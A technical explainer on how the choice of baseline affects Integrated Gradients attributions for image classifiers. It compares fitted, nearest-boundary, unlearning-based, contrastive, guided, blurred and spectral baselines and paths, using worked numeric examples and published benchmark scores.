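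The four-pixel strip shows that Integrated Gradients can still ignore a colour when the baseline is neutral. Suppose a classifier adds up the pixels, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. The strip's pixels add up to 2, so its logit is 0.2. If the training values of each pixel are spread evenly from black to white, the neutral baseline is 0.45 for every pixel, because 4 × 0.45 = 1.8. This is also the uniform maximum-entropy baseline. The attributions are −0.35, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.45, so the two middle pixels get almost no attribution although the model weights all four equally.

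One response is to average over many neutral inputs. A prediction is neutral if it equals the average outcome or, for a classifier, the overall frequencies of the classes. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, gives more weight to training examples whose predictions are closer to neutral, and adjusts the weights until the average prediction is exactly neutral. In an example with two features, expected gradients needed almost four times as many baselines to match this method's precision.

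In a linear model, though, this average still gives no attribution to pixels that match the average colour of the neutral images. The method also needs real examples with nearly neutral predictions. For ImageNet, these would be photographs for which the network gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001, and there may be hardly any.

### The nearest undecided input

Morasso and colleagues choose the undecided input closest to the one they are explaining. For the strip, this means subtracting 0.05 from every pixel, which gives 0.05, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.85.

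| Baseline | Pixel 0.1 | Pixel 0.49 | Pixel 0.51 | Pixel 0.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 everywhere | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Nearest undecided strip | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Both baselines leave the classifier undecided, but only the nearest one treats the pixels alike. The same holds for any linear model. If the logit is s(x) = w·x + b, the nearest undecided point is

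x' = x − s(x) × w / ‖w‖²

and the attribution of pixel i is

s(x) × w_i² / ‖w‖²

The pixel's colour no longer appears in the formula. Unless the image lies on the model's decision boundary, a pixel gets zero attribution only if its weight is zero, which is what a fitted baseline should achieve.

The valid range of pixel values complicates this slightly, because a black pixel can't become darker. If the model uses brightness as evidence for the class, the nearest valid baseline leaves a black pixel black, so the pixel gets no credit. That is reasonable, since the pixel is already as unfavourable to the class as it can be. If the model uses darkness as evidence instead, as it might for a killer whale's skin, the baseline is lighter and the pixel gets credit.

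The drawback is that, without the limits on pixel values, a linear model would produce the same map for every image it accepts, except for overall scale. In a deep network the gradients differ between images, so the maps do too.

Finding the nearest undecided input in a deep network is harder. Morasso and colleagues use a search for models with two classes:

1. Start from an example and run the network on it.
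2. Pick a random training example from the other class and move towards it, taking a longer step if the network is more certain.
3. Run the network again, and repeat until both classes have a probability of 0.5.

Repeating the search gives a collection of undecided points, and the closest one becomes the baseline. Morasso and colleagues prove that the search stops only at an undecided point. It may still not reach one, because they also allow the steps to shrink over time to prevent endless loops, and the search could then stall.

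They tested the search on four artificial datasets. The most complex had 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features, 53 of them informative. The undecided points agreed with those from an exact method on the two datasets with two features, and looked plausible in a projection of the other two. These tests show that the search finds the boundary between the classes, but not that the resulting attributions are right.

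The nearest baselines gave only positive attributions, while distant ones gave both positive and negative attributions. Morasso and colleagues regard the all-positive result as evidence of reliability. But this evidence is weak, because the linear formula squares the weights and so gives positive attributions for any accepted image.

The search also only approximates the nearest point. It moves towards other training examples, so a pixel that is black in the input and in all of those examples stays black. IG then gives that pixel no credit, even if the model uses it.

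### Making the model forget

Choi and colleagues look for a baseline by making a copy of the network partly forget its prediction. Their method, UNI, has three stages:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's error on the image with respect to its weights, and change the weights by one step in the direction that increases the error. In symbols, the new weights are θ̂ = θ + η × ∇L / ‖∇L‖, where L is the error and the step size η is 1.
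2. Return to the original network and search for a small change to the image that makes its output resemble the forgetful network's output on the unchanged image. The search takes ten steps and sets the Euclidean length of the change to 0.25 after each one.
3. Use the changed image as the baseline and run ordinary IG on the original network, with 15 steps.

The second stage compares the probabilities of all classes, not just the predicted one, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

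On six networks, the resulting baselines lowered the model's confidence by 70 to 95 percent, yet they look almost identical to the photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.25 spread over 150,528 channels typically changes each one by about 0.0006, or a sixth of one step on the 8-bit scale.

Choi and colleagues write that the baseline can erase or hide important features. It may do so for the network, but a person would still see the whale. The baseline is closer to an adversarial example, an image altered imperceptibly to mislead a network. IG's inventors warned against using such images as baselines because the alteration might carry a signal of its own. With such a baseline, the map explains why the network responds so differently to two nearly identical photographs, which is a narrower question than why it classifies the photograph as a whale.

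For baseline blindness, however, the method has the same advantage as the nearest undecided input. In a two-class linear model, if the search starts from the unchanged image, the difference factor for pixel i is

0.25 × w_i / ‖w‖

so pixels match the baseline only if the model ignores them. With a length of 0.1 instead of 0.25, the strip's baseline would be the nearest undecided strip in the table above. The published algorithm doesn't restrict pixels to the valid range, so even a black pixel can become "darker" and avoid a match. In a deep network, a pixel can still match if its gradient is zero throughout the search.

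Choi and colleagues say that UNI removes all outside assumptions, leaving only the model's own bias. But the choice of Euclidean distance is an assumption too. In a linear model, it makes attributions proportional to the squared weights, so a pixel with three times the weight of another gets nine times the credit. If the method instead limited the largest change to any channel, attributions would be proportional to the absolute weights, and the pixel would get three times the credit.

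The method scored better than IG with a black baseline on all six networks:

| Network | Monotonicity: IG | UNI | MuFidelity: IG | UNI | Insertion: IG | UNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| EfficientNet-v2-s | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
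| ViT-B-16 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

A high monotonicity score means that confidence rises steadily along the path. Such a score is unsurprising here, because the search is for a baseline with low confidence and the path is very short.

MuFidelity is a better test of the attributions. It replaces random sets of pixels, here a quarter of the image at a time, and correlates the change in confidence with the sum of those pixels' attributions. UNI's scores are higher than IG's, but even its best correlation is only 0.18. The scores of AGI, an earlier method that uses adversarial examples, are within 0.04 of UNI's on every network and higher than UNI's on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

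UNI has a much larger lead in the insertion scores, which are averaged over 10,000 photographs. These scores suggest that UNI ranks the pixels well, but they don't separate dark pixels from light ones. The evidence that UNI restores dark parts of objects is a set of example maps, including those from the ImageNet-C colour tests.

UNI's maps were also more stable when Choi and colleagues altered images slightly to change the explanation but not the prediction. For ViT-B-16, a Vision Transformer, the correlation between the maps of the original and altered images was 0.32 for UNI and 0.02 for IG. The published results for ResNet-18 match those for Swin-Tiny on all five methods tested, probably because of a copying error.

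### Forcing every pixel to differ

Akhtar and Jalwana don't try to put the zeros in the right places. Their baseline must differ from the photograph by at least a set amount δ in every channel, so by definition no pixel can match. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Blur the photograph to get a first baseline.
2. Change each channel slightly in the direction that brings the model's output closer to its output on the photograph.
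3. If a channel is now within δ of its value in the photograph, push it farther away.
4. Return any channel that has left the valid range to the nearest valid value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the logits are close enough.

The published algorithm doesn't quite guarantee what the definition requires. If a pixel is black and step 2 puts its baseline value just below black, step 3 pushes that value even lower and step 4 brings it back to black, so the baseline matches the photograph at that pixel. Pushing such values towards white instead would solve this.

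The method also counts a gradient along the path only if it has the same sign as the gradient at the photograph and is smaller in size. Akhtar and Jalwana use the term "valid path features" for the points that pass this test. The rule is meant to exclude points that don't lie between the absence and the presence of a feature.

However, because the rule averages only some of the gradients, the attributions are no longer guaranteed to satisfy completeness. The rule can also bring back the saturation problem. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is 0. No gradient can be smaller in size than that, so none of the points qualify and the only feature gets no credit.

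The method still did well in tests on ImageNet, where Akhtar and Jalwana subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. Besides its lead on ResNet-50, it scored 0.62 on DenseNet-121 and 0.40 on VGG-16, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 for IG with a black baseline. But much of the improvement didn't require a fitted baseline. Running IG from a plain image of the photograph's average pixel value achieved 38 to 59 percent of the gain, depending on the network. On CIFAR-10, the method improved on IG by only 5 to 16 percent.

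Akhtar and Jalwana report that their maps no longer give dark parts of objects lower scores. They base this on example photographs, so it isn't clear how often the problem remains.

### Baselines from the opposite class

Healthy tissue is a natural comparison for diseased tissue. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to microscope slides of tumours. The slides are large, so a program cuts them into patches, and a network converts each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network classifies the slide from these embeddings.

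A baseline of zeros has no clear meaning for an embedding. An average over the dataset is skewed towards the more common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide. For a slide with a tumour, Vu and colleagues therefore sample patches from 30 slides without one. This suits questions about why a model predicted one class rather than another. Hentschel similarly says that explaining why a bank rejected a credit application calls for comparing it with accepted ones. Sarpong and Commey list baselines from a chosen class as a separate type, suited to counterfactual explanations.

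The published scores give little evidence about whether this baseline helps. Vu and colleagues used it with every path method they compared, so their own method's lead comes from its different formula. On breast cancer slides, with a widely used classifier called CLAM, IG with the opposite-class baseline scored 0.891 for recovering the correct diagnosis as its top-ranked patches were added. Plain gradients, which need no baseline, scored 0.893. On one type of kidney cancer, IG scored 0.093 and a random ranking scored 0.092.

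The slides also can't show whether the baseline prevents colour blindness, because IG was applied to embeddings, not pixels. In a photograph, a feature that both classes share could still get no attribution. For example, all-black and all-white images both belong to the opposite class for the model that detects a dark pixel next to a bright one, but using either as the baseline would hide the pixel that matches its colour.

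## Would another path, or dropping the difference factor, solve the problem?

Sarpong and Commey treat the path from the baseline to the photograph as a separate choice from the baseline itself. But changing the path while keeping a black baseline does not help if no pixel's value reverses direction along the way, because the earlier proof covers every such path. A path can credit a pixel that matches the baseline only if the pixel leaves its final value and later returns to it.

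### Guided IG

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, changed the path to reduce noise. On the straight path every pixel moves at once, including pixels with large gradients that have nothing to do with the object. In one of their examples, the gradients stayed large over the last 70 percent of the path, although the output had almost stopped changing. Guided IG tries to move each pixel when the network is least sensitive to it:

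1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient for every pixel.
2. Set aside the pixels that already have the same value as in the photograph.
3. From the rest, pick the tenth with the smallest absolute gradients and move them towards their final values.
4. Multiply each movement by the pixel's gradient and add the result to its attribution.
5. Repeat until the whole image matches the photograph.

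Each pixel either stays where it is or moves towards its final value. With a black baseline, a black pixel has its final value before the first step. Step 2 sets it aside every time, so its attribution stays at exactly 0. Kapishnikov and colleagues also offer a version that forces the path back to the straight line at fixed points, called anchors. This doesn't help, because the pixel is black at every anchor too.

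Another path doesn't help nearly black pixels either, because their small difference from the baseline still limits their attributions. Guided IG may give them even smaller attributions than IG does, because it tends to move pixels when their gradients are small.

Guided IG did improve the maps in other ways. Kapishnikov and colleagues scored the maps against human annotations of the object, with 0.5 being no better than chance. On ImageNet with an Inception network and a black baseline, Guided IG scored 0.712 and IG scored 0.655. Averaging over a black and a white baseline raised Guided IG's score to 0.738. This gain is consistent with the black baseline hiding dark objects, but the test doesn't separate dark objects from light ones.

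The Guided IG paper concludes that the method performs well whatever the baseline, but its results for retinal photographs contradict this. Without anchors, Guided IG scored 0.619 on these photographs with a black baseline and 0.510 with two random baselines, while IG scored 0.833 and 0.791.

### Blur IG

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, define it as

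BlurIG_i(x) = ∫ ∂f(L(α))/∂L_i × ∂L_i(α)/∂α dα, from α = α_max to α = 0

where L(α) is the photograph after a blur of strength α. They say that the method needs no baseline, and they present it as a more systematic fix for dark features that a black baseline suppresses. The most blurred image still acts as a baseline, though, because the attributions add up to the photograph's score minus that image's score. But it is rarely black, so most black pixels have some distance to travel.

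How far they travel depends on the size of the object. Take a black disc 140 pixels across on a white background, and a maximum blur with a standard deviation of 35 pixels, the setting that Kapishnikov and colleagues used for Blur IG. At the centre of the disc, the most blurred image has the value

exp(−70² / (2 × 35²)) ≈ 0.14

so the centre moves by only 0.14 in total. A black pixel at the edge moves by about 0.60. The middle of a large dark object can therefore still be faint on the map.

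This fits Xu and colleagues' own description of IG as biased towards colour and Blur IG as biased towards shape. In their photograph of a baboon, IG with a black baseline emphasises light features, while Blur IG emphasises the outline of the head and limbs.

Unlike Guided IG, this path lets a pixel leave its final value and come back. A strip of four pixels shows how, with a simplified blur that first averages the pixels in pairs and then averages all four:

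| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most blurred | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half blurred | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sharp | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Pixel 1 starts and ends at 0.5 but is lighter in between. If a pixel moves by h and then returns, its attribution is

h × (average gradient on the way out − average gradient on the way back)

Suppose the model is f = x₁ × x₂, so the gradient for pixel 1 is the value of pixel 2. If the image changes in a straight line between stages, that gradient averages 0.625 while pixel 1 rises by 0.25 and 0.875 while it falls back. Pixel 1 gets 0.25 × (0.625 − 0.875) = −0.0625, whereas a straight path from the most blurred strip would give it 0.

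The new attribution isn't obviously better than zero. Pixel 1's attribution is negative, even though lightening the pixel would raise the output at every point on the path. The formula measures how much the gradient changed between the two legs, not how large it was, so a pixel that matches the baseline still gets zero if its gradient is large but the same on both legs.

Kapishnikov and colleagues regard credit from a round trip as an error, at least when the whole image returns to where it started. Every such loop has a reverse loop with the opposite attributions, so they argue that the correct attribution is 0 for every pixel. They tested IG and Guided IG on 50 random loops for each of 200 ImageNet photographs. Neither method achieved 0, but IG's squared error was about four to five times as large as Guided IG's on two of the three networks, and 3.6 times as large on the third.

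### Spectral IG

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* keeps an ordinary baseline and rebuilds the photograph from its largest structural components. For each colour channel, the method treats the difference between the photograph and the baseline as a grid of numbers. It splits this grid into a sum of simple patterns with a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each pattern is a list of values for the rows multiplied by a list of values for the columns. The path is

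γ(α) = x' + Σ_k φ_k(α) × σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

where σ_k is the strength of pattern k, and u_k and v_k are its row and column values. The factor φ_k rises from 0 to 1, and it starts earlier for stronger patterns, so broad structure appears before fine detail.

If a pixel is black in both the photograph and the baseline, the patterns add up to 0 at that pixel, but each one can be different from 0. A grid of two by two pixels with a black baseline is enough to show this:

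| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first pattern | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After both patterns (the image) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two patterns have strengths of 1 and 0.25. With the paper's default settings, the first pattern is complete at α = 0.4 and the second begins at 0.45, so the bottom right pixel rises from black to 0.2 and then returns to black.

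Now suppose the model looks for a dark pixel at the bottom right together with a bright one at the top left:

f = (1 − bottom right) × top left

The output is 0.75, and IG attributes all of it to the bright pixel. On the spectral path, the gradient for the black pixel averages −0.4 on the way out and −0.775 on the way back, so its attribution is 0.2 × (−0.4 + 0.775) = 0.075, only a tenth of the output. The bright pixel gets the remaining 0.675. The farthest-colour baseline with a straight path would give each pixel half.

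A black pixel still gets no attribution if its whole row or column is black, because every pattern is 0 there and the pixel's value never changes along the path. This applies to the black borders of MNIST digits.

The detour can also produce a negative attribution when lightening the pixels never lowers the model's output. If the model is instead the product of the two pixels, for example, the black pixel gets −0.075. Lundstrom and colleagues require that no attribution be negative in such a case, and IG meets that requirement. According to the Spectral IG paper, the method preserves IG's "full axiomatic guarantees", but this is true only of properties such as completeness, not of this requirement.

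### Spectral IG with different baselines

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* measures the effect of the baseline with DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the most important pixels is the same as removing all the others. A ranking therefore gets a high DiffID score if the output stays high when the low-ranked pixels are removed but falls sharply when the high-ranked ones are.

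On the earlier four-pixel strip (0.1, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.9), with black as the replacement value, inserting the lightest pixels first gives the outputs 0.9, 1.41, 1.9 and 2, which average 1.55. Deleting them in the same order gives an average of 0.45, so DiffID is 1.10. Ranking the darkest pixels first instead gives a DiffID of about −0.10.

In the ResNet18 comparison described earlier, IG's scores varied by 0.1471 across the zero, average-colour and blurred baselines, Guided IG's by 0.0780 and Spectral IG's by 0.0316. Spectral IG's worst score was higher than IG's best.

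This is good evidence that Spectral IG's overall ranking depends less on the baseline, but not evidence about dark pixels, because DiffID gives one score for a whole image. A method could ignore black pixels with one baseline and grey pixels with another and still get the same score. Plain gradients use no baseline, so their range would be 0 however poor their maps were. The paper doesn't report scores by colour, and it lists the fixed baseline among the method's limitations.

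### Leaving out the difference factor

A more direct remedy is to stop multiplying by the difference factor. What remains is the average gradient along the path.

Captum, an explanation library for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, has an option called `multiply_by_inputs` that controls whether the difference factor is included. Captum's *Neuron Attribution* documents it for a version of IG that explains the output of a single neuron. The option is on by default, so Captum multiplies the average gradient by the input minus the baseline. Switching it off leaves only the average gradient.

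Without the difference factor, all four pixels in the four-pixel strip score 1 with any baseline, because every gradient is 1. This matches the model, which treats them all alike. For the darkness detector, max(0, 0.5 − x), a black pixel with a black baseline scores −1 instead of 0, because lightening the pixel would lower the output.

However, the scores no longer satisfy completeness. The strip's scores sum to 4, but the model's output for the strip is only 2 higher than for a black baseline. Adding a fifth, black pixel to the strip would leave the output at 2, yet that pixel would also score 1. The scores show how strongly the model responds to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to the output.

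Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain this distinction with two investments. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years as

C = 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂

The final capital is more sensitive to the second investment, where each extra dollar adds 10 dollars, so new money is better placed there. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes more to the final capital, at 105,000 dollars compared with 10,000.

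Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, and they think an explanation should usually give the contribution. They also acknowledge that multiplying by the input often makes maps sharper, but that it isn't clear how much of that sharpness comes from the photograph itself.

Captum uses the same two labels, although Ancona's "local" refers to tiny changes around the original input, which an average gradient doesn't measure. In the earlier saturation example, the gradient at the input is 0 but the average gradient is 0.5. The average also depends on the baseline. With a white baseline, the black pixel in the darkness detector scores −0.5 instead of −1.

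Dropping the difference factor also makes the scores depend on units. If a program codes pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, each average gradient becomes 255 times smaller, while ordinary IG attributions stay the same. In a photograph this hardly affects the ranking, because the change applies to every pixel. In a table of medical data, measuring blood sugar in different units would change its score and could reorder the features.

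The average gradient is the better choice when a user wants to know which pixels the network responds to, whatever their current colour. For example, it would not hide a skin lesion network's response to hairs just because they are dark. But it would be the wrong choice for dividing a diagnosis score among parts of the image.

A deletion test measures the effect of removing pixels, so it doesn't compare the two kinds of map fairly. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing local and global explanations separately.

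A user can also keep the difference factor but analyse it separately from the average gradient. Morasso and colleagues argue for this because the product of the two can obscure what the signs mean. For the killer whale, a map of the average gradients could show whether the network responds to the black skin, and a map of the difference factors would show why IG leaves it out.
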